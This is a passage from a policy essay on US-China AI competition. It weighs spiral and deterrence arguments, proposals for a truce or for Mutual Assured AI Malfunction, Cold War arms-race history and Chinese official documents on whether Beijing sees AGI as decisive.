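A Chinese official who finds these plans threatening has read them correctly. Amodei and Aschenbrenner fear what China would do with a lead, but they propose using an American lead to make China give way. This is closer to what Van Evera calls tragedy than to a misunderstanding, and explaining American intentions more clearly would do little to calm Beijing.

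In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025), of Tsinghua University in Beijing, applies Herz's security dilemma to US-Chinese competition in AI. No binding treaty governs the technology, each side suspects the other, and each takes measures that leave both less secure. Washington describes its export controls, investment screening and blacklisting of Chinese firms as national security measures, but Beijing sees them as an effort to contain China's AI, preserve American hegemony and deny China its right to technological progress. Xiao also acknowledges that Chinese policies, such as the industrial plan Made in China 2025, made Americans more wary.

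Xiao, however, complains about the controls and the American slogan of "winning the AI race" without mentioning AGI or a decisive lead. This shows that a scholar at a leading Chinese university regards American policy as hostile, but not that claims about AGI made it seem so. An expansionist government would also welcome complaints of containment from its scholars.

### What Beijing might do

Werner thinks that if China's leaders came to believe that falling behind in AI meant permanent subjugation, they would have two logical responses. They could try to catch up or, if they thought they couldn't, try to stop everyone's progress by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Taiwan makes most of those chips, so she warns that a cornered China might intervene militarily there.

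Triolo also worries that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI and were using Taiwanese chips to get there, it might act against Taiwan in ways it would not otherwise have considered. He thinks the perception that the other side is ahead may matter more than any actual lead. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls and Chinese retaliation lead China to look for leverage, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

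So the third step could come true without China racing to build AGI. A country short of chips might find it easier to threaten a rival's AGI projects than to compete with them. Anyone who tests the spiral argument only by checking whether Chinese AI development sped up would miss such threats.

Triolo also describes a more bureaucratic way a race could start. The Chinese planning agency that approves AI data centres and the US Department of Commerce might each decide that the contest had come down to one or two companies. Each would then steer computing power to the companies it favoured, which would become targets for the other government.

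### Whether American restraint would change anything

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more concerned with racing than with talk about racing. They argue that a country that races changes its rival's perceived incentives. The rival may conclude that only racing can save it from domination, and may wrongly conclude that mutual restraint was never possible.

The argument starts with the payoffs that advocates of racing seem to have in mind, which form a prisoner's dilemma. Racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2, and restraint while the rival races 0. The argument then lowers the value of a mutual race to 1, because racing increases the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3, because a lead may not be decisive, for instance if rivals can steal the leading model.

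Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs racing is still never worse than restraint, and it is better if there is any chance that the rival will race. A government that treated its rival's behaviour as fixed would therefore race. The case for restraint has to come from their other point, that a government's behaviour affects its rival's.

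Suppose China is certain to race if the United States does. Racing is then worth 1 to the United States, and restraint is worth three times the chance that China reciprocates, so restraint is better if that chance is above a third. Now suppose China has a 50% chance of holding back even if the United States races. Racing is then worth 2, and restraint is better only if it raises China's chance of holding back above two thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend their numbers only as a ranking, but the calculations show that their argument depends on American conduct changing Chinese conduct a good deal. They take no position on how to treat a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they don't think one exists.

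### Why close rivals might call a truce

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released r1, a model that matched some recent American ones, and many Americans concluded that their country had to race harder. Goldstein and Salib (2025) drew the opposite conclusion in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*. They accept for the sake of argument that the winner of such a race could dominate the world.

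They compare the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner who starts at mile 9.5 while the opponent starts at mile zero should probably run, but two runners who both start at mile zero should agree to cancel the race. For example, if a country thinks being dominated would be four times as bad as dominating would be good, it should prefer a truce unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 80%.

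Goldstein and Salib consider the objection that an AI race has momentum, meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the last because better AI helps build still better AI. They reply that momentum gives a country with a big lead a reason to keep racing, but that evenly matched countries get little from their first investments, and each can cancel the other's gains by matching them.

Unlike the four-step argument, this one doesn't require China to be a security seeker, because an ambitious government that is afraid of losing could also want a truce. But a spiral theorist would say the argument leads to the wrong policy for a country that thinks it is far ahead, and Trump says the United States is ahead. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way one counts missiles, and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so the two governments may disagree about who is winning. If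 each puts its own chances at 85%, neither will want a truce, even though they can't both be right.

A truce could also fail if either side suspected the other of racing in secret. Goldstein and Salib suggest a joint laboratory, with one American and one Chinese chief executive, so that both governments could see that it was the best in the world. They think this could work because building the most powerful systems takes industrial facilities too large to hide.

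### The charge that Amodei ignores the security dilemma

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei warned at length about the dangers of powerful AI but still wanted the democracies to stay ahead of China. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, published soon afterwards in Current Affairs, complained that he "doesn't talk at all" about the security dilemma, and that by stressing hostility to China he was creating the danger he wanted to avoid. It also criticized "entente", his word for the alliance of democracies, as an unfortunate echo of 1914.

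The magazine proposes asking whether a country is aggressive abroad, which is close to asking whether it is a security seeker or an expansionist. This is a better question than whether the country is a democracy or an autocracy, the distinction Amodei uses, because how a government treats its own people doesn't settle whether it threatens others. But the magazine answers its question too quickly, giving a long list of American interventions and calling the Chinese threat baseless without mentioning Taiwan.

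Triolo recalls that Amodei warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". After DeepSeek's release, a ChinaTalk interviewer asked Amodei how he had come to favour export controls after years of such warnings. Amodei said he was still concerned about a race, and that his worry was about the two countries being equally matched. Goldstein and Salib also worry about close rivals, but they would respond with a truce, whereas Amodei would use chip controls to keep China from catching up.

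In the 2026 essay he argues that authoritarian countries would keep going if the democracies stopped, and says he sees no way to persuade them to stop. If he is right, the security dilemma has little bearing on what the United States should do, but if he is wrong, his essays are part of the provocation. The better criticism is therefore that he assumes he knows what kind of rival China is.

### How the race story spread in Washington

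According to Transformer, a publication about AI policy, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. *The New Yorker* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had warned American intelligence officials that year about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook's handling of personal data, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.

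The idea that AGI itself would be decisive took hold in government later. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Transformer reports that in the following years, it became popular in Washington to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give lasting dominance to whoever got it first. Transformer attributes part of the spread of these beliefs to researchers and foundations concerned with catastrophic risk, including Open Philanthropy, which Transformer discloses is its main funder.

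Talk of a race continued under Trump, but several officials doubted that AGI was near. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea "a distraction". David Sacks, then in charge of AI policy at the White House, said that winning meant a world that ran on American technology. Companies cited China to argue for policies they favoured. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on Trump's AI plan, including as a reason to relax copyright restrictions on training data.

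Transformer makes a good case that commercial interests helped to spread the story. The story could still be true, and Transformer allows that some of its advocates are sincere. The companies also wanted different things. Anthropic invoked the race to argue for keeping chips from China, while Nvidia said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This evidence is all about Washington and doesn't show how Beijing reacted.

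It does help with the fourth step. After DeepSeek's r1 came out, David Sacks said the model proved Trump was right to have revoked Biden's order on AI safety, and Amodei said it was a reason to tighten chip controls. Each treated a Chinese advance as a reason for the policy he already favoured. In spring 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI regulation. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group funded by Meta, said American lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign. If even support for regulation is taken to serve Beijing's ambitions, it is hard to see what China could do to look harmless.

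### Whether the claims move Beijing

Transformer reports one piece of direct evidence about China. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for a conference in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. A Chinese participant in one of the meetings said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

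This is an example of what Glaser described, where one country's policy changes who wins the arguments inside another. But the evidence is one remark by an unnamed person, who may have made it to get Americans to soften their language. The remark was also about guardrails and a race in AI generally, so it doesn't show that anyone in Beijing proposed a crash programme to build AGI.

Triolo is sure that officials in Beijing know of the claim that AGI is decisive, but he doubts they have thought through what it implies. If he is right, the third step has mostly not happened yet.

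The first step is also in tension with the third. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that China isn't racing partly because most of its influential policy advisers don't think AGI is imminent. But people who don't expect AGI soon have little reason to fear that someone else will get it first. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and count this as a reason why policymakers might not start a preventive war. For the same reason, American talk might not frighten policymakers into a race. Aschenbrenner published his essay in June 2024. By Rendall and colleagues' own account, more than two years of loud claims had not produced the race by October 2026, when China was still not obviously trying to get to superintelligence first.

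They would reply that they are giving a warning. Rendall and colleagues say that China "may feel compelled" to race if the story takes hold, and Werner's version also depends on Chinese leaders accepting the premise. Those leaders might accept it quite suddenly once AI becomes capable enough, but then the technology itself would be the main reason they accepted it. American talk could add the belief that the United States would use its lead to make China submit.

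The claims could also help create a race without persuading anyone in Beijing. Claims about AGI helped to persuade Washington to restrict chip sales to China, which wants chips for ordinary economic reasons and so has cause to respond whatever it thinks of AGI. Triolo says that even Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, now more or less admits that the controls sped up Chinese technology. This indirect route is more plausible than one that depends on Chinese leaders reading American essays. But it leads first to a Chinese drive for self-sufficiency in chips, which would make an AGI race easier to run later but isn't itself such a race. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has also repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

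### How ambitious China would have been anyway

The spiral argument also requires that China would have been less ambitious about AI if Americans had not made such claims. China's plan to lead the world in AI dates from 2017, years before Aschenbrenner's essay or the chip controls. Werner lists a $47.5 billion Chinese semiconductor fund, announced in May 2024, among China's responses to American pressure, but she also says it was the third such round of state investment in a decade. The heads of DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have said they want to build AGI. Werner concedes that whether China catches up depends far more on other things, such as its pool of talent and the methods and models that Western companies publish.

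A spiral theorist can answer that none of this shows a wish to dominate anyone. A government that wants economic growth will also pay for chips and data centres, so evidence of fear would have to come from measures that growth doesn't require. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that no race was under way because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between leading laboratories and countries, and many companies published their models' weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. If American claims and controls are frightening China into a race, we would expect its government to put far more money into a few projects, keep its researchers at home and stop its companies from publishing the weights of their best models.

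Werner says loud warnings about China would be reasonable if Beijing were fully committed and moving as fast as it could while Washington lagged behind. In August 2024 she judged that China was about a year behind.

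## The case that restraint would hand the lead to a rival

Believers in the deterrence model think Beijing already meets Werner's condition. They believe China's leaders want to be first in AI whatever Washington does, and would use a lead to coerce other countries. If the United States held back, they expect China would use the time to catch up and give nothing in return. They think a clear American lead would leave China little hope of winning and give Washington something to bargain with.

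Some of these four premises could be true and others false. China might be as ambitious as the premises imply and still react badly to an American lead.

*2028*, published in May 2026 by Amodei's company, Anthropic, states the case unusually fully. It imagines two versions of that year. In the first, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, closed the loophole that lets Chinese companies rent American chips in foreign data centres, and curbed "distillation attacks", in which Chinese laboratories open thousands of fake accounts and train their own models on the answers from American ones. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington has done none of this, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China puts them to work faster than the Americans do.

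### An ambition older than the chip controls

Anthropic, too, notes that China's drive to make its own chips began years before the American export controls. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, went further in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025), telling a Senate subcommittee that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want coexistence and is after "run-the-table dominance" of critical technologies and supply chains.

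Chhabra's evidence includes "dual circulation", a strategy that he says would free China from foreign inputs while making the rest of the world depend on Chinese products. He also cites a Politburo study session in April 2025, at which Xi Jinping told colleagues to "face up to the gap" in core technologies and "firmly seize the initiative" in AI. Chhabra reads this as a rare admission of weakness from a government that is mobilising to overtake the United States.

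A frightened government would also want its own chips, especially after a rival had cut off the supply. Making everyone else dependent is harder to explain by fear, but Chhabra recommends much the same for his own side. He wants American models running on American chips in data centres around the world, and he asks how to keep China behind in core technologies "for as long as possible". A Chinese official could use his testimony to build the same case against Washington. Chhabra shows that China is competing hard for advantage, but not that it would reject mutual restraint if it could rely on it.

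Members of Congress have put the case more simply. Quaggin (2026), in *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*, reported on a June event at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said AI could "create superpowers" like Spider-Man's, and cast America as the superhero and China as the supervillain. Senator Jim Banks, also a Republican, called the contest a moral race that America couldn't afford to lose. Two days before the event, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the biggest risk in AI was China getting ahead. In January the House had voted 369 to 22 to close the loophole on renting chips abroad, though by mid-May the Senate hadn't passed the bill. The House vote shows how many politicians now want to hold China back, but they may not all share Chhabra's view of what China wants.

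### What a lead would be for

Anthropic expects a Chinese lead to hurt people in China first. Surveillance and censorship have always needed large numbers of human enforcers, and powerful AI could replace them. This is a serious worry, but Anthropic's evidence about hacking is more directly relevant to foreign policy. In April 2026 the company gave selected partners Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to penetrate further into American infrastructure, where its hackers are already active. A government can deploy such a capability within weeks.

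Anthropic also thinks that a lead in AI grows, because better AI speeds up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, and increasingly on AI itself. Yet the company dislikes the word "race", because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Its position is therefore milder than the claim that AGI is decisive, although it also writes of "locking in" a lead while that is still possible.

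In Anthropic's good scenario, the United States also uses its lead. Its "overwhelming" advantage deters aggression and gives it leverage over China on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. So Anthropic expects whichever country is ahead to use its lead, and prefers that the democracies be ahead. Many readers will share that preference, but it gives China no reason to accept an American lead.

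### Why a clear leader might find it easier to slow down

The most original part of the case treats an American lead as a means of being careful. It follows from Amodei's worry that it is rational for evenly matched rivals to keep going. He told ChinaTalk that when American legislators try to restrict dangerous AI, opponents are right to reply that China would jump ahead. But if the United States were two years ahead, he said, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front.

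A country can get such a lead by speeding up, which leaves less time for safety, or by holding its rival back, as Amodei hopes to do with chip controls. He admits that the plan may be futile. He also distinguishes China from his American competitors because no law binds both countries the way a US law can bind every company in the United States. He would still try to cooperate with Beijing, and guesses that agreements might make things 10% safer. He thinks both governments would need overwhelming evidence that AI threatened them before they agreed to anything bigger.

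In the small game of trust, a lead raises s, the value of holding back while the rival races. A country that can pause for six months and stay ahead doesn't need to trust anyone during the pause, which is an advantage over a truce between equals. But this works only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety, and American companies also race one another. Without a law that makes them all pause, a two-year lead over China may do little to help a company that is only two weeks ahead of an American competitor.

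Anthropic adds that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the American lead is large. A weaker China would have more reason to want something from Washington, but also more reason to refuse any agreement that kept it behind or let foreign inspectors see how far behind it was.

### Restraint that Moscow did not return

Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's secretary of defense, told the House Budget Committee in 1979 that Soviet spending had shown no response to American restraint: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build". Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne (2021) wrote *The “Action-Reaction” Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* to rebut the idea that American nuclear programmes drive arms races. They found no evidence that American restraint had ever led rivals to hold back. Many of the former officials they interviewed cited Brown's remark. Franklin Miller,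 a former Pentagon and White House official, reminded them that Moscow didn't follow when the United States cut its land-based missiles to one warhead each.

People usually quote Brown's remark against restraint, but it is just as discouraging about building up, since the Soviets also built when America did. His successor, Caspar Weinberger, missed this in his Senate testimony of January 1981. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the testimony, he repeated Brown's line and concluded that an American build-up was "the best way to get the Soviets to stop". A rival that builds regardless of what the other side does may be following its own domestic aims.

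Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a 1995 study for the Pentagon, which concluded that the growth in Soviet numbers came mainly from a huge defence industry that needed steady production, but that the Soviets did respond to American advances in quality. This exception matters for AI, where countries compete mostly over quality. They also quote an official American history of the arms competition, which rejected sweeping generalisations about both action-reaction cycles and "inexorable Soviet designs".

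The history of biological weapons is more worrying for anyone who favours restraint. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972 and converted the facilities. The Soviet Union at first opposed a British proposal for a treaty banning such weapons, but changed its position in 1971 and helped negotiate the text.

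Its leaders were meanwhile planning the opposite. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates their decision to between 1969 and 1971. They set up a huge new programme to create germs better suited to war than those in nature, using genetic engineering, and ran it in secret until the Soviet Union collapsed. Western governments didn't notice for years, partly because their own restraint had led them to stop looking. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, describes how these governments closed intelligence desks, cut budgets, and moved or retired the people who understood the subject.

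The Soviet government's records are still secret, so nobody can say how far ambition, fear and lobbying each drove its germ weapons programme. Bangor Daily News' *Book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, after more than a decade of research, concluded that Soviet officials seem to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the Americans were still making it. American intelligence had encouraged the mistake by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret US programme through a double agent. Soviet biologists also had their own reasons. Their science had fallen behind, and Zilinskas says they "played the military card" to bring genetic engineering into the country.

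For a country deciding whether to hold back, it may not matter much whether a rival disbelieves its restraint or exploits it, because the rival will keep building either way. The Soviet biological weapons program therefore supports the premise that a country gains little from restraint that nobody can verify. It doesn't show what inspections would have done, because the Biological Weapons Convention didn't provide for any. The United States could also risk being wrong about biological weapons because it kept its nuclear weapons. People who call AGI decisive think a country that held back would have nothing comparable to fall back on.

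### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a well-known proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, uses the language of deterrence without accepting the deterrence model. It argues that any country making a bid for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Wang is an AI executive.

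The bid they fear most is an intelligence recursion, their term for AI systems doing all the work of designing their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, the country running it would get a decade of AI development in a year. That country might then lose control of its AI, which would threaten everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals.

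The rivals therefore act before the project finishes, starting with the mildest measures:

1. They spy on the developers' messages, devices and buildings.
2. They covertly damage training runs, for example by corrupting data or making chips fail more often.
3. They openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. They bomb the data centres.
5. They threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

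Hendrycks and colleagues think the early steps would usually be enough, because AI projects are easy to damage and hard to protect. Burying a giant data centre, for example, could make it take three to five times as long to build. They want countries to tell each other which acts would provoke which response, to build data centres far from cities, and to allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only runs chatbots. They also want an agreement not to fortify data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972 to keep each other vulnerable.

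Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose MAIM, agree with the spiral model that states compete to protect themselves, and they say China would react with alarm to an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence. But their remedy is to threaten sabotage. They also disagree with Anthropic about the value of a commanding lead, because they expect that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". A lead of 12 to 24 months might reassure Anthropic, but Beijing might see it as a reason for sabotage.

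The small game shows why the idea is attractive. Suppose that being at a rival's mercy is worth −8, so a government needs 90% trust before it will hold back. Suppose also that it can sabotage a racing rival with a 90% chance of success, and that success gives the saboteur 1, the value of a mutual race, and the sabotaged racer 0. Holding back against a racer is then worth 0.1 instead of −8, racing alone is worth 0.2 instead of 2, and the trust needed falls to about 24%. If sabotage works only half the time, the government needs 69% trust. The threat can also restrain an expansionist. A government that values a lead at 4 and mutual restraint at 3 no longer gains by racing alone if sabotage has more than a 25% chance of success. These numbers leave out the risk that sabotage starts a war.

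### Would anyone believe the threat?

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), was an early critique. One of its objections is that a country loses its superintelligence project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well try. If this is right, a sabotaged racer's payoff should be closer to 3 than to 0, and a government that valued a lead at 4 would nearly always take the chance.

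Mazarr restates their case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. The nuclear peace held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the normal means of enforcement.

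Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, had already replied to the original commentary. They say MAIM can be useful even against a country that races regardless. The country's rivals would raise the pressure in stages, and it would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. If it kept ignoring demands for inspection, its intentions would no longer be in doubt. They also say MAIM need not resemble nuclear deterrence, because it works by disrupting a project in advance and doesn't depend on retaliation.

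This is a fair answer to Mazarr's point about hundreds of targets. Delaying one project is much easier than destroying an industry, and Hendrycks and Khoja note that security at most laboratories is lax and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. It is a weaker answer on payoffs, because to make a state lose more than its project by racing, a rival has to threaten something beyond the project, and such threats are the most likely to lead to war.

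### Would anyone see the bid coming?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that neither country could reliably tell when to act. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms, which is why DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in Washington. A breakthrough might also come too fast to interpret, and the work is scattered among many laboratories. Spying creates another problem, because an agent who can monitor a rival's project can usually steal from it.

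Arnold worries about errors in both directions. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a rush to build superintelligence, and recommend sabotage. Or they might miss a new model architecture and do nothing while China won. Each government would also know that the other faced the same uncertainty. A government that thought its rival was about to attack would have a reason to attack first.

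Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They expect a recursion to take months or years, which would leave time to react. They also say a threat can work without a precise threshold. For example, no one knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, and that uncertainty hasn't made anyone want to test the limit.

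They are right that fear of a hidden breakthrough would exist anyway. But their advice not to fortify data centres would leave both countries open to a surprise attack, a danger Jervis illustrates with the vulnerable bombers of the 1950s. Inspections would help a good deal, though governments that trusted each other enough to allow them early would need the threats less.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of each step. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost completely. If so, he thinks it about 60% likely that China would use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and again about 60% likely that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25% chance of the whole sequence. These are one researcher's guesses,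 but they help show where people disagree. For example, someone who thinks Chinese leaders will never take superintelligence seriously would reject the first estimate and need not consider the others.

### A rival with nothing left to lose

Under the deterrence model, a country should stay ahead and stand firm. The obvious danger, described in MAIM, is that a rival facing permanent defeat may strike, or sprint for AGI, while it still can. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's programme or stealing from it. Even a thoroughly ambitious China could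 behave this way, because an ambitious country can also be afraid.

Anthropic makes a good case that a desperate China could not catch up by sprinting, because it would lack the chips. It cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But the shortage makes other responses more tempting to China, including sabotage and pressure on Taiwan.

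Delaney says China could reasonably expect fierce retaliation if it attacked the United States, and that it might instead count on following closely behind, perhaps by stealing American models. Mazarr doubts that a moment of desperation will come. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, with years between a discovery and its practical effect. He writes that, by most reports, Chinese experts do not see a moment of profound strategic disadvantage approaching.

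These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the deterrence argument considerably. If nuclear weapons and gradual progress would protect China in second place, they would protect the United States there too, and American restraint would be damaging but not disastrous. Anyone who argues both that America must not fall behind and that China will accept being behind has to assume that Washington would use a lead much more gently than Beijing would, and that Beijing knows this.

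Beijing would be hard to reassure because, as Delaney points out, a country with a decisive lead could break any promise it had made earlier. He suggests writing a rule into American AI systems against helping to overthrow foreign governments, but admits that Washington might not want to accept such a strict limit. Anthropic says that it respects the Chinese people and hopes for peaceful relations with China. But it offers this reassurance to the people while warning about the Party, which would decide whether to attack.

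Mazarr proposes that both countries pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and would disperse and protect its data centres, which is the reverse of what MAIM recommends. Like the deterrence theorist, Mazarr refuses to give up a significant lead, but the proposal does not aim for a commanding one. It would leave the two countries close together in AI development, a position in which Amodei thinks neither could stop for safety.

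## What China's leaders want from AI and whether they think AGI is decisive

Whether China would keep a pledge like the one Mazarr proposes depends on what its leaders want and on what they think AGI can do. These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Leaders who think AGI is far off have little reason to stake everything on it, whether they are ambitious or afraid.

| What the leaders want | If they doubt that AGI is decisive | If they believe that AGI is decisive |
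|---|---|---|
| Security | Make their own chips and depend less on American technology | Race out of fear, unless they trust the United States to hold back |
| A lead over the United States | Compete for markets, standards and military strength | Race whatever the United States does |
| Growth and order at home | Spread AI through factories, hospitals and government offices | Hard to sustain, because fear or temptation would probably take over |

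The spiral and deterrence models can explain a Chinese race for AGI itself only if China's leaders believe, or come to believe, that AGI is decisive. The main official documents published by the end of 2025 give little sign that they believed this.

### General AI in the official documents

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017 as a national programme for ministries and provinces to carry out. The plan mentions general AI once, among topics for basic research, as "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The translation is from Johnson (2025), *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Johnson treats the phrase as the start of a long official pursuit of AGI.

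The Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, has held two study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. At these sessions, an outside expert lectures, the members discuss the topic, and Xi gives a speech. State media then publish a summary. These summaries are authoritative about priorities because officials across the country look to them for guidance, but they are short and carefully edited.

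In 2018 Xi called AI a strategic lever for winning the initiative in global technological competition, and urged scientists to venture into its "uncharted zones". Johnson acknowledges that Xi did not use the term AGI, but finds in his remarks "a blueprint that presupposed AGI ambitions". The remarks are weak evidence for this, because a leader could call for bold basic research in any field.

China's top leaders first used the term AGI in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, when the Politburo stressed "development of artificial general intelligence". In a debate staged by ChinaTalk, a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic disagree about what this phrase meant. The Skeptic points out that the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean general-purpose AI, a system that does many different tasks. The Believer replies that human-level AI was just about all anyone was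 discussing that spring.

The bureaucracy's next steps are better evidence for the Skeptic. A couple of months later, an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, explained the term as AI that can do multiple tasks. The industry ministry included AGI in a funding round with the metaverse and humanoid robots, for projects that aimed at data centres with 1,024 chips. Officials would have asked for larger data centres if they had thought AGI was the decisive technology of the century.

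The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has translated the official summary of the 2025 session into English in full. In CSET's translation of Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi describes what China must do to "seize this critical moment and win superiority" in AI. Johnson translates the same words as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage". The Chinese, 占领先机、赢得优势, means roughly to get in early and gain an edge. Johnson added the word "decisive", and a reader who saw only his version could easily think Xi was claiming that AI gives a decisive advantage.

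Xi wanted breakthroughs in basic theory, advanced chips and software, all free of foreign control. He also told the Politburo to be "strongly oriented toward applications", talked about upgrading traditional industries, and devoted a paragraph to AI's "unprecedented risks".

DigiChina's *Forum* collected specialists' reactions to the session. Helen Toner of CSET noticed that the summary did not mention AGI, superintelligence or even large language models, and that the guest lecturer came from an older school of computer vision research. Kristy Loke thought the session showed that China expects to win through adoption. But Triolo thought the leaders probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat, partly because of a growing sense that the United States meant to reach AGI first and use a decisive strategic advantage against China.

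If Triolo is right, China's leaders already had the fear that the spiral model requires. But he inferred this fear from the circumstances, since Xi's reported remarks don't mention American plans for AGI. Triolo has also doubted elsewhere that Beijing has thought the matter through.

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI+" initiative, a directive to spread AI through science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones in 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson concludes that it "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark", but none of the passages he quotes from it contains the Chinese term for AGI. They concern AI agents, models for scientific research and "AI-native enterprises". The description of those enterprises as having "operating logics rooted in general intelligence" is Johnson's own.

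The latest five-year plan, which DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) calls a central orienting document for Chinese policy through 2030, again promises to extend "AI+".

### The dispute over whether China is racing to AGI

Johnson's stronger evidence comes from below the national leadership. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new institute to build "general intelligent agents" with core human cognitive abilities. In 2023 the city offered computing power, training data and research money for "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai named five branches of AGI for researchers to work on.

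The ChinaTalk Skeptic says that the fine print of such local policies is about health care, city management and self-driving cars. That is a fair reply to many of them, but an institute devoted to human-like intelligence is hard to explain as a mistranslation. Some part of the Chinese state plainly wants AGI. Johnson is also right that adoption and frontier research can support each other, so a government that pushes one may well want both. In the DigiChina forum, Johanna Costigan similarly described Chinese policymakers as tacitly supportive of AGI as long as it is economically useful and reasonably safe.

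On the other side, Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing over efficiency, adoption and physical products. Most leading Chinese models are free to download, and they have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Chinese companies are also putting AI into phones, cars, delivery vehicles and humanoid robots faster than most American companies. In The Wire China, Loke and Ó hÉigeartaigh likewise argued that Beijing puts long-term development first. Because Loke co-wrote that article, her reading of the Politburo session is not independent support for its view.

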